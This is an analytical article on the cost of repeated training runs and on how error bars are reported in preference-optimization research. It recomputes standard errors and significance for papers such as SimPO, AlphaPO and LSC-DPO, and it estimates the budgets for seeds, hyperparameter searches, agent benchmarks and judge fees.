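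| Judge fees at $20 per model | $480 | $1,360 |
| Total | $1,208 | $3,540 |

Two more seeds for every method would therefore have cost about $2,300. With a judge at GPT-4.1 prices, the total would have been below $1,700, most of it for training. The 44 extra runs would have taken just under four days on one machine with four GPUs.

Training each method three times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable gain from 5.7 to 3.6 points in the earlier example, where retraining changes a model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Authors who cannot afford to repeat the whole table could repeat only their own method and the strongest baseline. Doing this for both starting models takes eight extra runs and costs about $420 in total.

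Two more seeds in the larger study by Meng and colleagues would have required 72 more training runs. If each run took 8 GPU-hours, training would cost about $2,300 at the same prices. Judging the new models on all three test sets would cost about $3,200 at the 2024 prices. Judging would therefore have been the larger expense in 2024, but it would not be with today's cheaper judge models.

These budgets omit the initial SFT, failed runs, debugging, idle machines and any search for the right settings.

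### Hyperparameter searches

Finding good settings can cost much more than the final runs. Meng and colleagues tried 12 configurations for DPO, if they tested every combination of their settings. If Qu and colleagues had searched 12 configurations for each of their 11 methods on both starting models, the search would have taken 264 runs and 2,112 GPU-hours. Training would have cost about $8,400 and scoring every configuration on both test sets about $5,500, for a total of roughly $14,000.

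After a search of that size, retraining only the chosen configurations with two more seeds adds about a sixth to the cost. The larger the search, the harder it is to argue that these repeats were too expensive. However, they show only how much the score of a given recipe varies. Learning how much the outcome of the tuning itself depends on luck would require repeating the entire search for each seed, at about $28,000 extra.

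Qu and colleagues actually ran a smaller search. They narrowed down the settings of LSC-DPO on a separate subset of Anthropic-HH, a collection of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used recommended or standard values for much of the rest. Their tables also imply 39 further training runs in the main setup, mostly parameter sweeps, which would take up to 312 GPU-hours. Runs on Anthropic-HH take at most an hour each on the same machine. If they tried every listed value on both starting models and both parts of the dataset, the Anthropic-HH runs add about 320 GPU-hours.

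Together the side experiments took up to about 630 GPU-hours, while two more seeds for the main table would have taken 352. The authors had enough compute for repeated runs but used it to answer other questions. Sweeps are still useful, since they show how sensitive a method is to its settings.

### Agents and long conversations

Evaluation becomes expensive when a model has to do more than answer one prompt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's operators spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. These runs included 21,730 task attempts and cost an average of $1.84 per attempt, or nearly $500 per model-benchmark pair.

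A run on GAIA, a test that requires web search and other tools, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, the software around it, and how much text the agent may produce. A more expensive run can score lower. One agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Hugging Face estimates that running every evaluation eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Some noise would remain because the tasks would stay the same. The score of an agent that solves half of a 50-task benchmark has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, as in Wang's simple model, eight runs would lower the standard error only to 5.3 points.

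These figures do not transfer directly to method papers. Most of the money went to companies that charge for access to the models being tested, while a method paper usually tests a small model on the researchers' own GPUs. The figures do apply when researchers train or test a large model as an agent, and they show how quickly the cost of generating answers can exceed judge fees.

In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to replicate 20 published machine learning papers, and a judge model checks their attempts against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face calculates that an agent built on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20. Judging costs a further $66 per paper with o3-mini, or about $830 with o1.

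| PaperBench, one agent on 20 papers | o3-mini as judge | o1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees for the agent | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| GPU time, 12 hours per paper at $1.50 | $360 | $360 |
| Judge fees | $1,320 | $16,600 |
| Total | $9,680 | $24,960 |

Grading accounts for 14% of the total cost with o3-mini as the judge and about two thirds with o1. In a test against expert graders, o3-mini performed comparably to o1 at about a tenth of the cost. An expert grader would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. Even with the cheaper judge, three runs each for six agents would cost more than $150,000, because the agents themselves are expensive to run. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI created a reduced version that grades only the code, without running it, because many groups cannot afford the full benchmark.

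Alignment researchers also use multi-turn audits, in which one model, the auditor, plays a user and tries to draw bad behavior out of the model being tested. A judge then reads the conversation. Suppose a conversation has 30 turns and each side writes 500 tokens per turn. The auditor must reprocess the whole conversation before each new message, which adds up to about 435,000 input tokens. At current prices, one audit with GPT-6 Astra as both auditor and judge costs about $5.40. Caching, which discounts already processed text by 90%, lowers this to about $1.85.

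An evaluation with 500 such conversations would cost about $920 per model even with caching, compared with at most $10 for AlpacaEval 2. For the 68 models in the three-seed budget above, the total would be about $63,000. GPT-6 Luna's prices are one hundredth as high, so the same conversations would cost about $630. This saves money in practice only if a weaker auditor can still find the behavior the researchers are looking for.

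Judging long material is expensive even without a conversation. In *PlaylistEval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro processed an average of 107,000 tokens per pair of answers and cost 13 cents per verdict, more than ten times the price of an AlpacaEval judgment with GPT-4 Turbo. Running all 17 judges once over 630 pairs cost $340, and each ablation required another pass.

### Where cost is the obstacle

LMSYS's budget, which included OpenAI credits from Microsoft, limited it to one round of judgments. A second round would have cost about $875 for the 35 models on the leaderboard besides the reference. Skipping it may have been reasonable, since the judge's scores varied little in LMSYS's own repeat test.

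The AlpacaEval maintainers collected only one judgment per example from some of the judges they compared, citing time and price. A second judgment on each of their 648 examples would have cost about $9 with their GPT-4 judge. Time may have mattered more, since one of the older GPT-4 setups they tested took five hours to make 1,000 judgments.

For DPO and similar methods on models of about 8 billion parameters, cost is a weak explanation for missing repeats. Anyone who can pay for the main table and side experiments in a paper like *LSC-DPO* can usually repeat the most important comparison. Two more seeds cost $2,300, which equals about three days of expert work at the rate assumed in *PaperBench*. That can still be a lot for a student who rents GPUs, and four extra days on a shared machine can be hard to find before a deadline.

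Cost is a stronger explanation for larger models. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a run with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $280 instead of $32.

| Experiment | Once | Three times |
|---|---|---|
| Main table of *LSC-DPO*, 8-billion-parameter models | $1,200 | $3,500 |
| The same table with 70-billion-parameter models | $6,900 | $20,500 |
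| *PaperBench*, one agent, o3-mini as judge | $9,700 | $29,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 9 models on 9 benchmarks | $40,000 | $120,000 |

Reinforcement learning costs even more because the model writes new answers throughout training and each one needs a reward, which adds generation and judging to the training cost. If a judge supplies the rewards, a training run with 60,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt needs 480,000 verdicts. At $5.50 per 1,000 verdicts, the price PyPI lists for one GPT-4 Turbo judge, judging would cost $2,640 per run. The cheapest judge in *JudgeArena* would cost $120.

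The results may also vary more from run to run. With the seed standard deviation of about 5 points used in *What Broke & Why*, detecting a 2-point gain takes 98 runs per method. If each run occupies eight H200 GPUs for two days, at a cost of about $1,500, comparing two methods would cost about $300,000 before any judge fees. Three seeds per method would be affordable, at about $9,200 in total, but the minimum detectable gain would still exceed 11 points. In this case the budget does limit what researchers can establish, and supporting claims of small gains requires either a much less variable training recipe or much more funding.

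Outside testers of the newest models face limits that money alone does not remove. Cottier estimates that a thorough evaluation of frontier capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also described having days instead of weeks before a release and sharing one connection to the model with other testers. They quickly reached its usage cap, which ruled out large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, says these problems arise because AI companies grant access voluntarily. Researchers who train open models on their own machines for method papers do not need such permission.

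## Which repeats and ablations published papers leave out

Repeating the main comparison costs little for models of about 8 billion parameters, so many research teams could afford to do it. It is harder to tell how many do, because the available surveys cover error bars, significance tests and general reporting habits, mostly in neighboring fields, rather than how many training seeds method papers use.

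### Surveys of published papers

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the statistical power of common types of experiments in natural language processing, meaning how likely each type was to detect the differences researchers usually look for. They based their estimates on a set of existing papers and datasets.

- GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests. Several of its test sets were so small that most attempted comparisons with the best existing model lacked adequate power.
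- In studies where people rate the output, the most common design had too little power to detect the small differences that researchers often study.
- In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 point in BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. By the normal approximation used earlier, the power for half a point would be only about 26%.

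These figures describe typical designs and do not show how many published gains were false. They also predate the use of language models as judges.

Low power does less harm if authors report their uncertainty, but many have not. *evalci* cites a 2018 survey of papers from ACL and TACL, a leading conference and journal in natural language processing, which found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 papers that introduce benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. If those papers were a random sample of 400, the 95% interval would be about 13% to 20%. The share among method papers could be higher or lower, because researchers who introduce a benchmark have different aims from those who claim that their training method performed best on one.

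The closest count of repeated training comes from model cards, the descriptions that accompany published models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) drew 200 cards at random from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, excluding the top 100. Three of the 200 (1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.3%) gave results for more than one training run. Half used a template that lists the training settings, the seed (42 by default) and one run's score. Two cards, one of them from the top 100, stated that the released model was the best of three seeds. The best of three runs of the same recipe scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. Model cards are much less formal than papers, and a card may omit repeats that an accompanying paper reports.

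*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines alignment papers directly. The registered plan calls for at least 30 papers and two coders. In the published pilot, Navaie coded ten papers alone: four on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpreting models' internals and one on robustness.

| Marker | Papers that met it | 95% interval |
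|---|---|---|
| Cites independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Reporting completeness | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |

Navaie argues that independent verification cannot be common even at the upper limit of 27.8%. This conclusion holds only if the ten papers represent the field. The independent verification marker is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams can rarely replicate a claim before publication. None of the five markers records how many times the authors trained their models.

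In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. A second coder scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83% of the 24 shared scores (weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Every group of papers scored zero on both full reporting and uncertainty accounting. Full marks for uncertainty accounting require a structured list of assumptions and possible failures, and a paper with good error bars could still score zero. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in all groups, but the results table gives 0.75 for the four papers on human feedback and 1.0 for two of the other groups. Navaie selected the eight papers deliberately, so the averages are weak evidence about the field.

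A larger and more careful review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), covers 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half study the security and safety of language models, and the rest apply the models to security tasks. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two independent reviewers for each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those the reviewers found.

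Two of the nine pitfalls make repeats harder to carry out or interpret, though missing repeats are not themselves among the nine. One is failing to identify the exact version of a model, which prevents anyone from running the same experiment again. The other is ignoring how much results depend on the wording of a prompt. Each appeared in more than 20% of the papers. The low share of discussed pitfalls also limits what Navaie's nine out of ten figure can show, since a paper can have a thoughtful limitations section that misses the weaknesses most relevant to its results.

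### What the NeurIPS checklist accepts

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. Under its guidelines, authors should answer "yes" to Question 7, on statistical significance, if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the data split or the random starting point of training.

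Authors may answer "no" if they justify it. The guidelines' example of a proper justification is "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive". According to the guidelines, a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, although reviewers consider the checklist and usually prefer a "yes".

NeurIPS accepts computational expense as a reason for omitting repeats, and its example includes no cost estimate. But Question 8 covers the compute for each run and for the whole project, including failed experiments. A reviewer could use those figures to check whether repeats would really have required too much compute.

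Earlier checklists left similar room for interpretation. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that at NeurIPS 2019, authors marked error bars as not applicable to their results in 36% of papers. Only 34% of reviewers who answered a question about the checklist found it useful for judging a submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) covers four language-processing conferences, where authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of all questions but to fewer than half of those about running time, hyperparameter search and expected performance. Both studies rely on authors' reports about their own papers.

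Whether an error bar includes the training seed matters a great deal, but the choice of approximation matters little on large test sets. Some researchers consider the rules for reporting error bars misguided. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, calls them arbitrary and asks why anyone should care whether a person who ran some code ten times had "properly" accounted for normal approximations.

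### The reasons authors give

*MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a defense against attackers who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, gives the fullest justification for not repeating its experiments. Its checklist states that the improvements are large, that experiments with language models take a lot of compute, and that not repeating them is "standard in the LLM community". Large improvements can justify skipping repeats if someone has already measured how much scores vary between seeds, but the other two reasons cannot replace that measurement.

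Papers outside alignment also cite cost and custom as reasons for leaving out repeats. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites "common practice" in a field where repeated runs are "often prohibitively expensive". That expense is plausible for pre-training, which teaches a model from scratch. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025), on choosing which model should answer a request, attributes its missing error bars to "computational costs" without giving an amount.

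Other alignment papers answer a different question from the one on the checklist:

- *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of ways to clean preference data, answers "yes" because it averages rewards from several reward models. An average alone is not an error bar.
- *BPO* (2025), which revises DPO's model of preferences, offers only "the experiment results that support the main claims of the paper".
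- *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives "[NA]" as its justification, although the paper includes experiments.

*SHARP* (2025), a paper on generating problems for reinforcement learning, states that its main tables have no error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.

Some alignment method papers report repeated runs. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports all its results as averages over ten random seeds. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, each with a different data order and subsample. Repeats are therefore feasible for some teams, but these two examples don't establish how common they are.

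### Six preference-optimization papers

Four more papers give some information about noise or cost. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), on learning from pairs of answers that are close in quality, puts its standard errors in an appendix. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) also puts its standard errors in an appendix, and it takes its baseline scores from *SimPO*. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an open model as the judge. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) mentions replicated experiments in an appendix.

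The table adds two papers discussed earlier. It is an illustration, not a survey, because the six are not a random sample.

| Paper | Repeats and error bars | Models | Test sets, ablations and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | No training seeds stated; typical standard errors in an appendix | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | Main table on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench; β schedules on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama only; no cost limit stated |
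| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Standard errors across prompts, in an appendix | Llama-3, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 |
| *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* | Standard deviations and 95% intervals, in an appendix | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard; temperature ablation on a dialogue task |
| *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* | Win rate after every pass through the training data | An 8-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval 2, with a locally run judge to "manage costs" |
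| *Learning Where It Matters* | Replicated experiments, in an appendix | Models with 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters | Standard public benchmarks; training takes about twice as long as with SimPO |
| Najafi and Fyshe | Scores averaged over two judges | Four, with up to 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2 prompts; all ablations on a 360-million-parameter model |

The AlpacaEval standard errors in the first three rows measure variation across prompts, not across training seeds. The software prints them with every score, so obtaining them takes no extra work.

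Even these standard errors need checking. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 14 of the 16 standard errors match the formula for plain wins and losses on 805 prompts almost exactly. Both exceptions are Llama results. The new method has a raw win rate of 36.65%, for which the formula gives a standard error of 1.70 points, but the table lists 0.92. For a competing method, SelectiveDPO, the table lists 1.76, but the maximum possible at that win rate with 805 prompts is 1.62. A copying error or a different number of scored prompts could explain the mismatch. Either way, a reader who relied on the printed values would think the new method's score almost twice as precise as it probably is.

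### Ablations in *LSC-DPO*

Qu and colleagues ran an ablation that was too imprecise for its purpose. LSC-DPO adjusts β in response to how training is going. To test whether this feedback matters, they also trained models with three fixed schedules that change β between the same starting and final values. They used Llama-3-8B and scored the models only on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
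|---|---|
| DPO, constant β | 19.2% |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1% |
| Linear schedule | 19.7% |
| Exponential schedule | 20.3% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% |

The paper's table has no error bars, but an appendix gives typical standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points. If each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points if they are unpaired, or 1.1 points if they are paired with a correlation of 0.5. The three schedules score between 0.1 points below DPO and 1.1 points above it, so the experiment cannot show how they rank or whether any of them helps.

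Qu and colleagues conclude that a changing β alone cannot explain the improvement. This conclusion depends on LSC-DPO's lead of 2.4 points over the exponential schedule. The lead would be significant in the paired test if training runs did not vary, but with a seed standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would rise to 1.8 points and the lead would no longer be significant. Running two more seeds for all five methods would have cost about $430 at the prices used earlier.

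Some of their other ablations hardly need repeats. Raising the initial β from 0.01 to 0.80 lowers DPO's win rate from 19.2% to 6.6% and LSC-DPO's from 22.7% to 15.2%, and noise of the size assumed here could not produce such drops. Qu and colleagues then test a correction for poor initial values, which raises the win rate by 5.1 and 4.5 points for the two largest values of β but by only 2.0 and 1.9 points for the two smaller ones. Only the two larger improvements are convincing on their own, although the win rate rises in all four cases.

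A third ablation varies LSC-DPO's target, which sets how strongly the loss keeps responding during training. Qu and colleagues tried eight values on AlpacaEval 2. They had already used separate data to narrow the target to a range of 0.35 to 0.45. Within that range, the main table uses 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, the values with the highest AlpacaEval 2 scores for each model. If those scores influenced the final choice, the reported gains are inflated. Averaging over the three tested values in the range reduces the lead over DPO from 3.5 to 2.4 points for Llama and from 4.9 to 2.7 points for Qwen.

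In the same paper, Qu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their Anthropic-HH experiments, calculated from GPT-4's verdicts on individual prompts. They could have estimated this kind of noise for the β schedules without another training run.

### Cost and the rival explanations

Cost limits how often experiments are repeated. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used only five seeds because of "limited computing resources", even though seeds were its subject and it trained RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which tried to reproduce software engineering studies, planned 30 repetitions but capped costs at $500 to fit its budget. Readers often cannot check such limits. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) found that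 none of eight agent benchmark papers disclosed the cost of running the models, though this finding relies on one person's scoring.

A tight budget can also change the design without removing repeats. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* uses a locally run judge instead of a paid one. Scoring a model takes about 30 minutes on one GPU, which would cost about $2 at the hourly rate used earlier.

Page limits can explain why three of the six papers put standard errors in an appendix, but not why nobody repeated an experiment. NeurIPS (2026) does not count technical appendices or the checklist toward the page limit, and its checklist guidelines let authors put supporting evidence in an appendix.

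Reviewers' demands are a more plausible cause, but the evidence is thin. A reviewer can easily spot a missing baseline, and adding one may improve a paper's chances of acceptance more than a third seed would. This would fit Qu and colleagues' choice to compare 11 methods and run dozens of parameter sweeps. Yet nothing in the checklist studies suggests that reviewers punish careful reporting. At NeurIPS 2019, many "yes" answers on the checklist were associated with higher acceptance rates, possibly because stronger papers also tend to be better documented. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewer guidelines now have separate categories for negative results and for novel ideas that one paper cannot fully validate, though most submissions still fall into the general category.

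The best-documented rival explanation is that authors reuse existing protocols. Qu and colleagues follow the training setup and evaluation of *SimPO*, which reports one score per method on each test. Half of the model cards in the random sample came from a template built around one run. *MetaDefense* cites common practice as a justification.

Copying baseline scores from an earlier paper strengthens the habit of leaving out repeats. It saves money, but it makes repeats of the new method less useful because the baseline's uncertainty still depends on the earlier paper's runs. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point for each method and the copied score comes from one run. Training the new method three times instead of once lowers the training-run part of the standard error of the difference from 1.41 to 1.15 points. Training both methods three times would lower it to 0.82.

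Unrepeated ablations can also be defended on principle. An experiment that helps researchers decide what to try next can tolerate more error than one that supports a headline claim. Under Navaie's proposed code, exploratory work should mainly label its conjectures and list its uncertainties, while claims that steer research also need an analysis plan and a replication package. By that standard, a quick search over start thresholds doesn't need extra seeds, but the comparison of β schedules does, because Qu and colleagues use it to explain why their method works.

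If cost were the main obstacle, repeats should be most common where runs are cheapest. The β-schedule comparison has only one score per method even though it was cheap to run, which habit explains better than cost does. One paper can't show whether this is true across the field, and authors may come up with the reasons they give in a checklist after the experiments are over. A better test would count training seeds in a random sample of method papers and compare the counts with the compute reported for each paper under question 8.

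## Published gains compared with the papers' own error bars

Several method papers give standard errors across prompts in an appendix. A reader can combine the standard errors of two scores to get the unpaired standard error of the gain between them and test whether the gain is significant. This test leaves out variation between training runs.

### SimPO and its eight baselines

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in four settings. Two start from the base models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after SFT, and two from the developers' chat versions, called Instruct models. SimPO beat the best of eight baselines by 3.6 to 4.8 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Each method has one score per setting, with no repeated training.

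An appendix reports a "standard deviation of win rate" of about 1 point for each model. This must be the standard error across prompts, since the verdicts on individual prompts vary by tens of points. It applies to the raw win rate, so the last three columns below compare SimPO with the baseline with the highest raw win rate.

| Setting | Length-controlled lead | Raw lead | Standard error of raw lead | Raw lead in standard errors |
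|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 4.1 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Three of the four raw leads are significant even without pairing. Length may explain part of these leads, since SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's. If the length-controlled rates have similar standard errors, the length-controlled leads are 1.8 to 2.6 standard errors. Including an assumed seed standard deviation of 1 point, as in earlier examples, reduces them to between 1.5 and 2.0. No single setting is then convincing, and the case for SimPO depends on its lead in all four.

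Uneven tuning probably explains little of this lead. If Meng and colleagues tried every combination of the hyperparameter values they list, they tested 48 configurations of SimPO and only 12 of DPO. But by the same count, they also tested 48 configurations of R-DPO, a DPO variant that penalizes length and was the strongest baseline by length-controlled win rate in three settings.

Meng and colleagues offer randomness as an explanation for small differences on MT-Bench, and it could also explain some of those on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3-8B Instruct, SimPO scored 33.8% on Arena-Hard (95% interval 32.0% to 35.9%) and R-DPO scored 33.1% (30.9% to 35.3%). Meng and colleagues later rebuilt the preference data for this model with a better reward model, which scores candidate answers. SimPO and DPO then tied at a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, though SimPO kept a length-controlled lead of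 5.5 points.

### AlphaPO against SimPO

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, generalized SimPO. Let p be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to an answer's tokens. SimPO's reward for the answer is β log p. AlphaPO replaces it with

β(1 − p^(−α))/α

which approaches SimPO's reward as α approaches zero. A positive α makes the reward change more steeply where p is low.

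The paper reports a relative improvement over SimPO of 7% to 10% in length-controlled win rate for the Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, or 3.3 percentage points for each. The table shows the raw win rates, for which the paper gives standard errors. The reward models PairRM and ArmoRM ranked answers to make the preference pairs.

| Instruct model and reward model | SimPO | AlphaPO | Gain | Standard error of gain | 95% interval for gain |
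|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 36.9% | 41.0% | 4.1 | 2.03 | 0.1 to 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, PairRM | 31.1% | 34.1% | 3.0 | 1.96 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 46.5% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 2.08 | −3.0 to 5.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 67.4% | 65.9% | −1.5 | 1.97 | −5.3 to 2.4 |

The first row shows that two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. SimPO's 95% interval runs from 34.1% to 39.7% and AlphaPO's from 38.1% to 43.8%, but the gain is narrowly significant. The intervals would separate only if the gap exceeded 1.96 × (1.42 + 1.45) = 5.6 points, whereas a test of the difference requires 1.96 × √(1.42² + 1.45²) = 4.0 points. The second threshold is lower because the two scores are unlikely to have large errors in opposite directions at the same time.

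On Arena-Hard, the intervals overlap for both models trained with PairRM data. Llama gained 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 3.0 points, and Mistral gained 0.2, with a margin of 2.8. Both results are compatible with no gain and with a gain of 2.5 points.

A paired analysis could detect smaller gains. If the judge's verdicts on the two models in AlpacaEval 2 had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gain would run from 1.3 to 6.9 points for Llama and from 0.3 to 5.7 for Mistral. A correlation of about 0.4 would be enough to make the Mistral gain significant. However, a seed standard deviation of 1 point would widen the Mistral interval at a correlation of 0.5, which would then run from −0.9 to 6.9 points.

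Gupta and colleagues compared the models prompt by prompt, counting the prompts on which AlphaPO beat the reference answer and SimPO did not, and those on which the reverse happened. They call the first count significantly higher but report no test. McNemar's test needs only these two counts. It divides their difference by the square root of their sum, and a result above 1.96 is significant. If AlphaPO's lead in plain wins on Mistral was also 3.0 points, or 24 of the 805 prompts, it would be significant as long as the two counts added up to fewer than about 150.

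### Reruns and the choice of α

Gupta and colleagues retrained the baselines themselves, so their SimPO results can be compared with the original paper's, which came from nearly the same recipe. Their SimPO model had a raw win rate of 36.9% on Llama-3-8B, against 40.5% in the original paper, and 31.1% on Mistral-7B, against 34.8%. These gaps of 3.6 and 3.7 points are about as large as the gains claimed for AlphaPO. Compared with the original SimPO scores, AlphaPO would be 0.5 points ahead on Llama and 0.7 behind on Mistral.

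Gupta and colleagues retrained eight DPO and SimPO models. Six had a lower length-controlled win rate than Meng and colleagues originally reported, one matched it and one exceeded it. The in-house comparison is still the fairer one, since data, hardware and software can differ between laboratories. The lower scores may also reflect the winner's curse, since Meng and colleagues reported each method's best result after tuning.

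AlphaPO's own scores may contain the same kind of inflation. Gupta and colleagues started from good SimPO settings and searched over α and, where useful, the learning rate and margin. Their main table uses the α values with the highest length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the test used for the headline result. Picking the best of five equally good configurations would inflate the score by about 1.7 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and a seed standard deviation of 1 point. The paper does not report how many configurations they tried for each result.

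### Three meanings of an error bar

Authors use the same notation for three kinds of variation:

| Error bar over | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The sample of prompts | Would these trained models rank the same way on other prompts of this kind? |
| Decoding seeds | The random draws when a finished model answers | Would these models score the same if they answered the same prompts again? |
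| Training seeds | The training run | Would the method win again if researchers retrained both models? |

The figures for SimPO and AlphaPO are of the first kind. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide an example of the second in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, treats a preference as a judgment of how far an answer falls short of the best available alternative. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on the three judged test sets and on mathematics.

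The judged results have no error bars, but a reader can calculate an upper limit for them. On 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate cannot exceed 1.76 points, so any unpaired gap above 4.9 points is significant. With the smaller model, RePO won 43.7% of comparisons and DPO won 25.8%, a gap far above that threshold. The closest competitor was KTO, which learns from answers labeled good or bad. It won 38.9%, and the gap of 4.7 points is just below the threshold. On Arena-Hard, KTO beat RePO by 3.3 points.

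For the mathematics tests, an appendix gives means, standard deviations and 95% intervals over five seeds. Each finished model answered the same questions five times at a temperature of 0.7, so these intervals reflect only the variation from decoding. Kim and colleagues accurately describe their comparisons as robust to "sampling-induced variability".

AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, shows most clearly how much such an interval leaves out. The smaller RePO model averaged 33.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over the five seeds and an interval of 27.0% to 39.0%. At this accuracy, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22. The spread over seeds implies that about 0.09 of this comes from decoding, leaving 0.13 for differences between problems. The standard error of the five-seed average is then √(0.13/40 + 0.09/200), or 6.1 points. An interval that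 also accounts for the choice of problems runs from about 21% to 45%, twice the width of the published one.

Averaging over decoding seeds is still worthwhile. With greedy decoding, which the main table uses, DPO beat RePO on AMC23 by one problem (32.5% to 30.0%). Averaged over the five sampled runs, RePO led by 8 points.

The appendix does not cover training seeds. Another figure shows means and standard deviations over "five random seeds" for DPO and a variant of RePO, but Kim and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the models for each seed. In the mathematics experiments, they tuned settings only for RePO and its variant, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the baselines.

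### When a smaller standard error means nothing

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) introduces UIDPO, a method that rewards answers according to how evenly information is spread over the words. Li and Xu compared it with a SimPO model they had retrained from Llama-3-8B Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the standard error was 1.50 points for UIDPO and 1.54 for SimPO. Li and Xu write that a smaller standard error "implies more stable performance", but they misread a standard error over prompts as a property of the model.

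For plain wins and losses, the standard error is simply √(p(1 − p)/n), with win rate p and n prompts, so it is largest at a win rate of 50%. Li and Xu's other tables, which use Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, follow this formula closely:

| Model | Raw win rate | Published standard error | Formula with 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIDPO on Llama, best setting | 56.2% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Llama before preference optimization | 43.7% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
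| Mistral before preference optimization | 13.4% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| UIDPO on Mistral, global term only | 4.7% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

If Li and Xu's reading were right, the last model would be the most stable, even though it loses almost every comparison. GPT-4 Turbo can also give fractional verdicts, which lower the standard error further when the judge is less certain. The difference between 1.50 and 1.54 could therefore come from slightly less certain verdicts. It doesn't show whether UIDPO would score the same after another training run.

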